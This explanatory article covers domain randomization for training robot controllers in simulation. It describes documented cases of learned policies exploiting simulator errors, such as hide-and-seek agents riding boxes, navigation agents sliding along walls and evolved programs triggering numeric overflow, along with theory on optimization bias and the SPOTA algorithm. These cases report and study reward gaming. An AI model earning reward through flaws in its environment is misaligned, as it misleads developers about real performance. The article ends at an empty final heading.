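# Domain randomization across simulators as a defense against exploiting simulator errors

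## Training robots in simulation and the gap to reality

Domain randomization is a technique for training a robot controller in simulation so that it also works on a physical robot. A simulator is a program that predicts how a robot and its surroundings will move, and every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. With domain randomization, engineers train one controller in many versions of the simulated world, varying the masses, the friction or even the simulator itself, so that the controller gains little from exploiting the errors of any one version. Researchers have used the technique on robots that walk, fly and handle objects.

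### Why robots learn in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes more trials than a physical robot can easily perform. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours to learn to move about without collisions. Learning his own task, a maze with a simple memory test, would have taken more than 17 months of continuous running on the robot, but took about four hours in simulation on a workstation of the time. Physical robots also run out of battery, break, and need somebody to return them to their starting position.

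Simulation avoids most of these problems and lets researchers repeat a run exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, reports that current simulators use graphics processors to run thousands of robots at once. It also cites a racing drone that beat human champions using a controller trained in simulation.

### What a simulator computes

The simulator keeps a *state*, the position and velocity of every moving part and object. It receives an *action*, the command the controller sends to the motors, often a target angle for each joint. It uses both to compute the state a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation.

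Each step has several parts. A motor model converts the command into torques at the joints. A collision routine checks which bodies touch, usually on simplified shapes such as boxes and spheres, because checking the detailed geometry would be slow. A contact solver then computes forces that keep the touching bodies from sinking into each other, along with the friction between them. In the usual friction model, two surfaces stick until the sideways force exceeds a fixed multiple of the force pressing them together, and that multiple is the friction coefficient. Finally an integrator advances time. In one simple and common scheme,

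$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t \, M^{-1} f_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \Delta t \, v_{t+1},$$

where $q$ stands for the positions, $v$ for the velocities, $M$ for the masses and inertias, $f_t$ for the sum of all forces and torques, and $\Delta t$ for the length of the step. The part of a simulator that handles motion and contact is its *physics engine*. MuJoCo, Bullet and Isaac Gym are well-known examples.

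The controller is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot observes into actions, and today it is typically a neural network. After each step, the simulator also computes a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task, such as the distance a walking robot has covered. The policy's *return* is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that run the policy many times and adjust it to increase its return. The simulator computes this return without checking it against the real robot, so the return includes the effects of any simulator errors.

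The *reality gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on the robot. (Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, and reserve "reality gap" for the differences between simulation and reality.) *Zero-shot transfer* means running a simulation-trained policy on the robot with no further training.

The size of the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes a four-legged robot whose best simulated gait had a score that differed by more than 100% on the hardware. For other high-scoring gaits from the same project, the difference was under 10%. Those gaits came from a search that used a handful of tests on the real robot to learn where the simulator was accurate, then avoided gaits outside that region. A single simulator can therefore predict some behaviors well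 and others very poorly, and the top-scoring behavior may not be one it predicts well.

### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and exploits

Suppose a robot has to push a box that weighs 20 newtons across a table. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, so the box slides once the push exceeds 10 newtons. The true coefficient is 0.7, so the real box needs more than 14 newtons. A policy that has learned to push with 12 newtons succeeds every time in simulation but doesn't move the real box. This is a *parameter error*, meaning that the equation is adequate but a number in it is wrong. Friction, mass, inertia and delay are all hard to measure exactly, and some of them drift as a machine ages.

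A *structural error* lies in the form of the equations, so changing parameter values cannot remove it. Most simulators treat the links of a robot as perfectly rigid, while real links bend and vibrate under load. A model without air flow cannot produce drag at any setting. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such omissions, including play in the gears, heat in the motors, and the battery, whose voltage sags when several joints accelerate at once. The real motors then deliver less torque than the simulated ones, just when the robot needs it most. Integrator errors are also structural because no value of mass or friction cancels them, although a shorter time step reduces them and slows the simulation.

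Parameter errors and wrong modeling assumptions call for different remedies. Engineers can reduce a parameter error by *system identification*, which means recording the real robot and fitting the simulator's parameters to the recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that fitting may not help when the model's assumptions are fundamentally wrong, as when it treats a soft body as rigid. Much of the trouble comes from contact. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of five physics engines against motion-capture recordings of a real robot. The engines reproduced the robot's own movements accurately but did worse once it interacted dynamically with objects.

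A *simulator exploit* is behavior that earns a high return only because the simulator is wrong. For example, when a finger hits the box very fast, the contact solver might let the two overlap for one step and then drive them apart with an enormous force. A policy may discover that a sharp jab sends the box flying to the target. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis say it is common for simulated robots to burst their own joints because the burst throws the body forward at high speed.

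The jab and the 12-newton push both fail on the real robot. If an engineer corrects the simulator and trains again, the robot learns to push a little harder, but it no longer learns the jab, because the jab's whole reward came from the error. The pushing policy was calibrated to the wrong table and exploited nothing. An exploit can rest on either sort of error, though; for example, friction set too high would let a running robot take corners that no real floor allows. A drop in performance on the real robot is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, since plain mismatch produces the same drop.

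### The idea of domain randomization

Domain randomization leaves the errors in place and changes what the policy trains on. Before each run the training program draws a new version of the world, for instance with friction anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0, a slightly heavier arm and a longer motor delay, and the policy does not control which version it gets. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, if $\xi$ stands for the drawn properties and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that version, training maximizes the average

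$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

A push of 12 newtons now fails in many versions, and so does a trick that needs one particular wrong number. The method is based on the hope that a policy trained on enough variation will handle the real world as one more variation of the simulator. This hope is easiest to justify for parameter errors, because the true value may well lie inside the range. If every version leaves out air flow, the real world is not among the variations, and success depends on whether a policy that tolerates the other changes also tolerates air flow. Varying numbers within one physics engine is called *parameter randomization*. Training one policy in several engines is called *multi-engine training*, and it also varies the equations wherever the engines differ.

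### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, researchers in *evolutionary robotics* bred robot controllers instead of training them by reinforcement learning. They scored a population of small neural networks on a task, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for many generations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. That year, Husbands and Harvey at the University of Sussex suggested adding more noise to a simulation than the real robot shows, to blur the simulation's deficiencies.

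In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimeters across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulation from careful measurements of the robot and evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the noise level they had measured on the robot, and five times with twice that level. Then they loaded the controllers onto the Khepera and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, out of ten.

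| Noise in the simulation | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each score is based on the experimenters' subjective judgments of only five controllers, and Jakobi and colleagues describe the support for the blurring idea as inconclusive. The individual failures are more instructive than the averages. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the arena in simulation by turning exactly ninety degrees at every wall. The real robot never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side. Another controller, evolved with double noise, relied on the extra noise that was meant to hide the simulator's errors. When it faced the lamp squarely, both of its light sensors read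 just too low to drive the wheels, but in simulation random fluctuations kept pushing the readings over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, and there the controller jittered on the spot.

Two years later, Jakobi concluded from that second failure that a controller can come to rely on noise at a constant level, as it can on any other dependable feature of the simulated world. The variation has to change *between* trials, so that each controller's score averages over different worlds. His method first separates the interactions that the task needs, which the simulation has to model at least roughly, from everything the programmer made up to fill in the rest. It then varies the first group slightly from trial to trial and the second so widely that no controller can exploit it.

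Jakobi's maze experiment used randomization to handle a large structural error in the simulation. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, notice on which side a light shone, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no T-junction. It moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi scrambled the infrared readings from that stretch of wall, so that they were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimeters, along with its length, the robot's starting angle, its steering and the response of its sensors. On the real robot, the controller he tested made 60 runs in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimeters wide and performed the task satisfactorily in all of them, even though the narrowest corridor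 was outside the range it had evolved in.

Jakobi called his general claim the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. Later writers often repeat its boldest clause, that it does not matter how inaccurate the simulation is, but this holds only if the simulation follows his recipe. Someone has to identify the made-up parts before randomizing them. Jakobi calls this identification the most difficult part of the work, because many of those parts are subtle by-products of how the programmer wrote the model. In the maze, he knew exactly where his simulation was false. Too much variation also prevents reliable controllers from evolving.

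Using several simulators saves the engineer some of that work, because independently written programs differ in ways that nobody had to list beforehand. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009), a doctoral thesis, presents a common interface to many physics engines and tests thirteen of them on friction, bounce, collisions and jointed bodies. None performed adequately on everything. Boeing then evolved controllers for a two-legged robot and an underwater vehicle on several simulators, and reports that they outperformed controllers from earlier approaches or from a single fluid model. *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Bräunl, 2012) developed this into a method that runs the simulators side by side during evolution and uses the differences between them to set the range of variation. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used a second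 simulator more simply, as a filter. Eaton evolved a kick for the humanoid robot Nao in one program, checked it in another, and only then tried it on the robot, where it worked "with reasonable fidelity". These methods can guard against some structural errors that varying the parameters of one simulator cannot, but not against simplifications that all the simulators share.

In 2017, Tobin and colleagues randomized the images that a robot's camera sees in simulation. A neural network trained only on rendered scenes may fail on photographs, so researchers render the scenes with many variations. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that researchers now vary textures, colors, lighting, object positions, and the camera's placement and field of view. These variations need not be realistic. Muratore and colleagues note that random color patterns found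 on no real object have made object detectors more robust, but they knew of no work in which physically impossible dynamics, such as a body with negative mass, had helped. Unlike unrealistic colors, which still leave a usable image, a negative mass can make the simulation unstable.

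## Documented cases of policies exploiting simulator errors

Published accounts of simulator exploits go back to the 1990s. Most are anecdotes from researchers who watched a simulated creature do something impossible, and few groups measured how an exploit affected a physical robot's performance. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected such anecdotes for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by asking on mailing lists for people who evolve programs and virtual creatures. They received 90 and published 32. Because they chose the striking ones, the collection is evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

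Some reported cases result from a badly chosen reward rather than a simulator error. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or wriggle like snakes, but evolution produced tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. A real tower would also fall, so varying the masses or friction would not have helped. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

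### Free energy in simulated bodies

Sims's swimming creatures did exploit the simulator. His program advanced time with a simple Euler method, an integrator that treats forces and velocities as constant for the length of a step. This does little harm in slow motion and a great deal in fast motion. The textbook example is a mass bouncing on a spring. If the program computes the new position and the new velocity both from the old values, the energy $E$ of the mass grows at every step:

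$$E_{t+1} = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\, E_t,$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the bounce in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a mass that bounces once a second gains 0.4% per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains 39%. (The integration scheme in the previous section moves the position with the *new* velocity, which prevents this steady growth for an ideal spring.) Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the surplus energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

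Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a particular way, the code applied a force that threw the creature into the air. This motion is easy to spot in an animation. Once Sims had patched this error and another, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells in a simulator that, to save computing time, used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and at the resulting long time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The physics engine then pushed them out with an upward force. Repeated many times a second, this made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping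 on ground contact, raising the minimum body size, and changing the rule for setting the time step.

The bursting joints mentioned earlier are a similar case. A physics engine usually represents a hinge as a constraint, and at every step the solver computes forces to hold the two links together. A violent enough motion can pull the links apart faster than the solver corrects them. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis built simulators on three physics libraries (Bullet, ODE and Dart) and had trouble with the reality gap in all of them. They point out that an exploding robot is easy to recognize and discard. Exploits that look like ordinary walking are harder to catch.

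A suspicious score can also reveal an exploit. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums that hold the arresting cable. He expected the search to take many generations, but it returned nearly perfect solutions almost at once. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he checked the physics simulator. The evolved programs produced a force so large that its stored value overflowed to zero. The simulator therefore registered no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and a landing that would have been catastrophic received a perfect score.

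The creatures and the landing program were never tested outside simulation. These anecdotes show that optimizers find errors in integrators, collision code and number formats, but not how much those errors matter for building a working robot.

### Hide-and-seek and the riding of boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, which also stayed in simulation. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. Hiders earned a point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. The agents were spheres that moved by applying a force to themselves. They could also grab a nearby box or ramp, or lock it in place so that the other team could not move it.

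After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter.

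Agents could ride boxes because of how the researchers had defined movement. An agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box it held beneath it moved with it. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because their feet push the crate backward as hard as the crate pushes them forward. The error lay in the model of the agent's actions, although later writers often describe the trick as an abuse of the physics engine, which only applied the force it was given. Testing only MuJoCo's contact calculations would not have revealed the error.

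OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several more from the same project. Hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. The researchers did not correct the box riding, but the hiders countered it by locking every box before they built their shelter.

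Hide-and-seek is also an early example of how randomization protects a policy only from errors that vary between games. Every game had a different layout, with random walls and rooms, three to nine boxes, and one to three players on each side. This variation did not prevent box riding, because the rule that allowed it was the same in every game. In fact, when Baker and colleagues reduced the variation, fewer stages in the sequence of strategies appeared.

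### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator for training robots to navigate scanned indoor spaces. In 2019, the Habitat Challenge, a public competition between navigation methods, ran entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a method that wins the challenge would also perform best on a real robot.

Researchers set up obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 meter room, scanned it with a 3D camera, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They then ran nine trained policies in both the real room and the simulation, using three obstacle layouts, five routes per layout, and three attempts per route. Half of the 810 runs were on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, and these took about 40 hours.

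To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues defined the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot, it is the ordinary correlation between the two lists,

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. A value near 1 means that a policy that does better in simulation also does better on the robot. Near 0, simulated results say nothing about which policy to choose. The coefficient does not measure how well the robot performs, and a simulator that flatters every policy equally can still reach 1.

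For the success rate, the coefficient was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The researchers found a cause in how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent hit a wall, the simulator let it slide along it. Many game engines do the same because it makes the controls feel smooth to a human player.

The policies had learned to slide around obstacles as a shortcut. Besides success rate, the challenge used a score called SPL, which gives successful runs more credit for shorter paths. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to end, so an agent could press into an obstacle, slide around it, and get credit for a straight path through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors force it to stop on contact.

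Kadian and colleagues changed Habitat so that it could run without sliding. They then tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of simulated motor noise. They kept the combination with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no motor noise.

| | Settings of the 2019 challenge | Settings after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
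| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in opposite order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is large, but the figures of 0.844 and 0.875 are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best of 22 combinations of settings, chosen and scored on the same nine policies in the same room. Adding motor noise made the simulator's predictions worse, even though the noise was based on measurements of the real robot, possibly because the noise model did not match conditions in the lab.

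The researchers changed only the simulator in which they tested the nine policies, so the table shows a more accurate test, not better performance by the robot. Kadian and colleagues write that sliding policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results for individual policies are milder. The three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in SPL on the robot, and the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. This comparison is confounded because those six were also trained with motor noise and the other three were not.

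The effect of sliding is clearer in tests on a larger collection of scanned homes and offices, though these tests were only in simulation. When the researchers turned sliding off, SPL fell by 0.24 to 0.31 for the three policies that had trained with it. It fell by 0.09 to 0.25 for the other six, which had never had a chance to learn to exploit sliding. Part of the inflated score therefore came from exploitation, and part came from sliding making the task easier for every policy.

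### Parts that overlap

Assembly is a harder test of contact physics, because a few tenths of a millimeter determine whether a part fits. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies in Nvidia's Isaac Gym to pick up pegs and gears and insert them into holes and onto shafts, with gaps of 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters between the parts. A simulator fast enough for reinforcement learning cannot always prevent such parts from overlapping, so a policy can collect reward by forcing a peg into solid material.

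Tang and colleagues accepted that the engine would make this error and changed what the policy learned from it. In each run, their program picks 1,000 points in and on the simulated peg and finds how deep any of them lies inside the other part. If the greatest depth $d$ is more than 1 millimeter, the training ignores the return from that run. If it is less, the training multiplies the return by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon),$$

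where $\epsilon$ sets the scale. A run without overlap keeps its full return, and a run with $d = \epsilon$ keeps about a quarter.

Researchers compared four ways of training the insertion policy, testing each in 5,000 simulated trials. Ordinary training, the 1-millimeter filter alone and the weighting alone each had a success rate below 40%. Combining the filter and the weighting gave a success rate of 84.9 to 87.6%, depending on how much overlap the researchers tolerated when they counted a success.

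Ordinary training did badly in simulation even when successes with deep overlaps were counted, so the exploit did not lead to high success there either. The policy may have earned partial reward for a peg that was close to its target but stuck in the wall of the hole, and this may have drawn it away from learning a proper insertion.

In 600 trials on a real Franka robot arm, the finished system succeeded 83 to 99% of the time, depending on the task. The system also had a new reward, a training schedule of increasing difficulty, and a controller that corrects small position errors, so the trials can't be used to determine how much the overlap check contributed. Tang and colleagues varied the starting positions and added noise to the observations, but did not randomize masses or friction because they already knew the robot's dynamics well. Their results show that a team that knows where its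 simulator fails can sometimes do without randomizing the physics.

### Recent cases in PhysX

Much of today's robot learning runs on Nvidia's PhysX engine, and two 2026 studies document errors in it. Pham's master's thesis, *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), studied simulated objects with moving parts, such as cabinets, laptops and staplers. Many libraries of 3D objects contain shapes but not masses or hinge stiffness. Pham compared four ways of filling in these values and trained a policy on each version of each object in Isaac Lab, with 4,096 copies of the scene running in parallel.

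The policies closed a cabinet drawer 100% of the time with all four versions. But in several versions, the drawer sprang back or oscillated after contact in a way no real drawer would, and the policies responded by pushing repeatedly. This behavior did not show up in the success rate. Pham noticed it by looking at recordings and concludes that such policies exploit the simulator.

This is a borderline case under this report's definition, because the rebound made the task harder and the reward for a closed drawer did not depend on it. The policy had adapted to a badly modeled drawer, as the policy with the 12-newton push had adapted to the wrong table. Pham repaired the objects by having a vision-language model propose their physical values and the simulator check whether each object stays stable. Average success over nine tasks was 97.5% with these objects, compared with 45.7% for the next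 best version. The policies trained in this experiment never ran on a real robot.

Simulator errors can also work against a policy. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that rank robot policies by their success in simulation. In one test, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

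A fault in the collision routine of PhysX 5.3.1 sent a can flying in a simulated basket task. The routine discards triangles below a certain size as degenerate, and pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that limit. As a result, it computed an overlap of about 2 centimeters between a can and a wall that were not touching. The solver removed the whole false overlap in one step, which launched the can. With the smaller limit of a later PhysX release, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on five such tasks, up from 89, and no can flew.

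The error also changed the ranking of policies. Zhou and colleagues compared five policies for which they had real-robot results. The released engine ranked the wrong policy first, while the repaired engine's ranking matched the real-robot order.

These tests used only finished policies, so the researchers did not observe a policy learning to exploit the fault. However, training in that engine would have rewarded lucky throws. In 19 of the same policy's successful runs, an object was thrown, usually a can that happened to land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed those runs with the throw slowed down, 10 failed. On another benchmark, they found objects that stuck to an open gripper, an error that could teach a robot to carry things without closing its fingers.

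How much these faults matter depends on the engine and its settings. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 positions near the one from which it had flown. PhysX threw the can in 91% of them, while MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually, threw it in 5%. A stiffer contact setting raised MuJoCo's rate to 42%. A policy that depended on such throws would do much worse under MuJoCo's default settings, and training in several engines is meant to make use of such differences.

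### Learning where the simulator is right

The *transferability approach* of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, which produced the well-predicted four-legged gaits in the previous section, learns which kinds of behavior the simulator gets wrong instead of trying to correct the simulator. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis explain that an engineer can't easily correct for an effect the simulator does not model, such as air flow, especially from only some twenty experiments. They say it is easier to learn which kinds of behavior go wrong, since many exploits, such as exploding joints and impossible jumps, are easy to recognize.

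The method describes each simulated behavior by a few measurements from the simulation. The researchers run a small number of behaviors on the robot and record the difference between each real score and the simulated one. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict the mismatch for behaviors that have never run on the robot. Evolution then selects for both a high simulated score and a small predicted mismatch.

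On the four-legged robot, simulated and real scores differed by less than 10% for these gaits, compared with more than 100% for the best gait found in simulation alone. The comparison comes from one robot, and it measures how well the simulator predicted each gait, not how fast the robot walked. A drawback of the method is that it steers away from any behavior the simulator predicts badly, including those that would have worked better in reality than in simulation.

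In a further experiment, the same group generated thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot in a simulation of the intact machine. They then damaged the real robot and let a search algorithm choose which gaits to try on it. For every kind of damage they tested, the algorithm found a good gait within about a dozen trials. The simulation had a large, obvious error, since it still modeled six working legs, but the trials on the real robot identified gaits that worked despite it.

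Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like simulators to estimate their own reliability. Among other methods, they propose running each behavior many times with different values for quantities such as friction, and treating a large spread in the scores as a sign of low confidence. This varies the simulator as domain randomization does, but to filter finished behaviors rather than to train them.

### What the repairs required

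In all these cases, a person or a test had to reveal the error before anyone could deal with it. Feldt distrusted a score. Kadian and colleagues looked at the collision rule only after hundreds of runs on a robot. Tang and colleagues knew beforehand that their parts would overlap and wrote a check for that fault. The transferability approach does not require diagnosing the error, but it does require a robot on which the bad behaviors can fail.

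Zhou and colleagues built a tool that automatically flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot could make it move. On the can task, engineers reviewed 40 flagged clips and found 37 implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so people had to check them before anyone could correct the scores.

Fixing one simulator error may expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The same difficulty arises when the simulator is a trained neural network, where there may be no line of code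 to correct.

Domain randomization is meant to work without a search for the simulator's error. The engineer varies friction, contact stiffness and time step length without having to know which of them is wrong.

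## Why optimization seeks out simulator errors

A training program can find a simulator's errors without being designed to. It compares a very large number of policies and keeps those with the highest simulated return. A policy can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its return, and the return alone doesn't show which. The more policies the program compares, the more likely it is that one with a badly overestimated return ranks first.

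Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. Underestimates do not cancel the overestimates, because underestimated options are less likely to be picked.

### Simulation optimization bias

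Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, defined the bias for robots trained in randomized simulators. Suppose the training program draws $n$ simulators $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ from a family, such as one physics engine with many possible friction values, and scores each policy by its average return over the draw:

$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\xi_i).$$

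The *simulation optimization bias* is the expected maximum of this estimate minus the maximum of the expected return:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average return over the whole family, and the expectation runs over the simulators that training might happen to draw.

The bias is never negative. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest average return over the whole family. In any draw, the top score is at least the score of $\pi^*$, since $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates. Averaged over all possible draws, the top score is therefore at least $J(\pi^*)$, which the definition subtracts. The bias is zero only if $\pi^*$ gets the top score, alone or tied, in practically every draw.

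Training may select a policy worse than $\pi^*$, so the selected policy's score overstates its average return by at least $b_n$, and often more.

Adding simulators never increases the bias on average. Leaving out each of eleven simulators in turn gives eleven groups of ten. A policy's average score over all eleven simulators equals the mean of its average scores over the groups. Optimizing for each group separately could find a different best policy for each, so the top score on all eleven simulators cannot exceed the average of the groups' top scores. Each group is itself a random draw of ten simulators, so the expected top score with eleven simulators is no higher than with ten. The other term in the definition of the bias does not depend on the number of simulators.

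Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that will shoot a passenger straight up on either Mars or Venus. The passenger doesn't know which planet it is and wants to fly as low as possible, but can only control how far to stretch the spring. The best stretch differs between the planets, and Venus has a probability of 0.7. With the paper's values, the best compromise gives an average height of about 30 meters. Someone who samples only one planet can tune the spring to it and expect a height of zero, so the bias is 30 meters. It falls to about 14 meters with two samples and 0.91 meters with thirty.

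Averaging also changes which policies score well. For a single parameter with mean $\bar\xi$ and a small variance $s^2$, the average return is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,\xi)] \approx J(\pi,\bar\xi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2 J''(\pi,\bar\xi),$$

where $J''$ measures how sharply the return curves as the parameter changes. A trick that works only at one friction value has a narrow peak there, so $J''$ is strongly negative and averaging lowers its score. A policy that works about equally well at all friction values loses almost nothing.

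Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, prove a general version of this relation and test it by choosing settings for learning algorithms, using either one simulator fitted to limited data or the average over many refitted copies. In a simulated choice between two uncertain payoffs, with only 25 earlier observations to fit, averaging reduced both the average loss and its variability. Some of that gain is specific to their problem, where exploring too little increases the loss far more than exploring too much. They also assume that the data come from the environment in which the algorithm will later run, so their simulators have sampling error but no shared error.

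### SPOTA: stopping when the gap is small

Muratore and colleagues use the bias to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm is called SPOTA, for Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment. It estimates the *optimality gap* of a candidate policy $\pi_c$, which is the return the candidate gives up, on average over the family, compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi_c) = \max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\pi_c).$$

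The true gap can't be computed exactly because it involves infinitely many simulators. On a finite draw of simulators, the natural estimate is $\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi) - \hat J_n(\pi_c)$. If the candidate $\pi_c$ was not trained on those simulators, $\hat J_n(\pi_c)$ is right on average, and the estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly $b_n$ on average. The estimate therefore tends to be too cautious, but the excess shrinks as the draw grows.

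The algorithm works as follows.

1. It draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them, using a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO.
2. It draws a fresh set, copies the candidate, and trains the copy on the fresh set to obtain a *reference policy*. It does this 20 times.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulators, with identical starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much more the reference earns.
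4. It resamples these differences 1,000 times to obtain a 95% upper confidence bound on the average gap. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise the algorithm trains again with more simulators.

If a reference does much better than the candidate on the reference's own simulators, the candidate is overfitted to the simulators it trained on. This check takes a lot of simulation. With the paper's settings, only a fifth of the simulated experience in each round trains the policy that will run on the robot.

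The check also depends on how well the references learn. Reinforcement learning does not always find the best policy, and a reference sometimes did worse than the candidate it started from. When this happens, SPOTA substitutes another reference that did better on that simulator, or counts the difference as zero. If training is too weak to improve any of the references, the estimated gap will be small even for a poor candidate.

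Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the center, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They randomized about twenty quantities for the Ball-Balancer, including friction, motor efficiency, gravity and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. Training stopped when the bound on the gap fell below 50 points for the Ball-Balancer and 60 for the Cart-Pole, and the final bounds were 46 and 55. Each time step earns at most one point, and a run lasts 2,000 or 2,500 steps.

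For comparison, they trained one policy with PPO on the manufacturer's parameter values alone, and another with EPOpt, a method that also randomizes the simulator but concentrates on the worst fifth of the runs. When they varied one parameter at a time in simulation, the plain PPO policy lost performance as ball mass, friction or delay moved away from the manufacturer's values. The other two policies maintained their performance over a wider range.

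The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt worked in most runs on the real machines without further training. The policy from plain PPO succeeded in 2 of 40 runs on the Ball-Balancer and in none of 10 on the Cart-Pole, although it had solved both tasks in simulation. These results are good evidence for randomization on two simple balancing tasks, but weaker evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt also transferred without one. The failures of plain PPO do not prove that it exploited simulator errors. Muratore and colleagues suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failures on the Ball-Balancer, which would be an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the machine.

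### A worked example with risky and safe gaits

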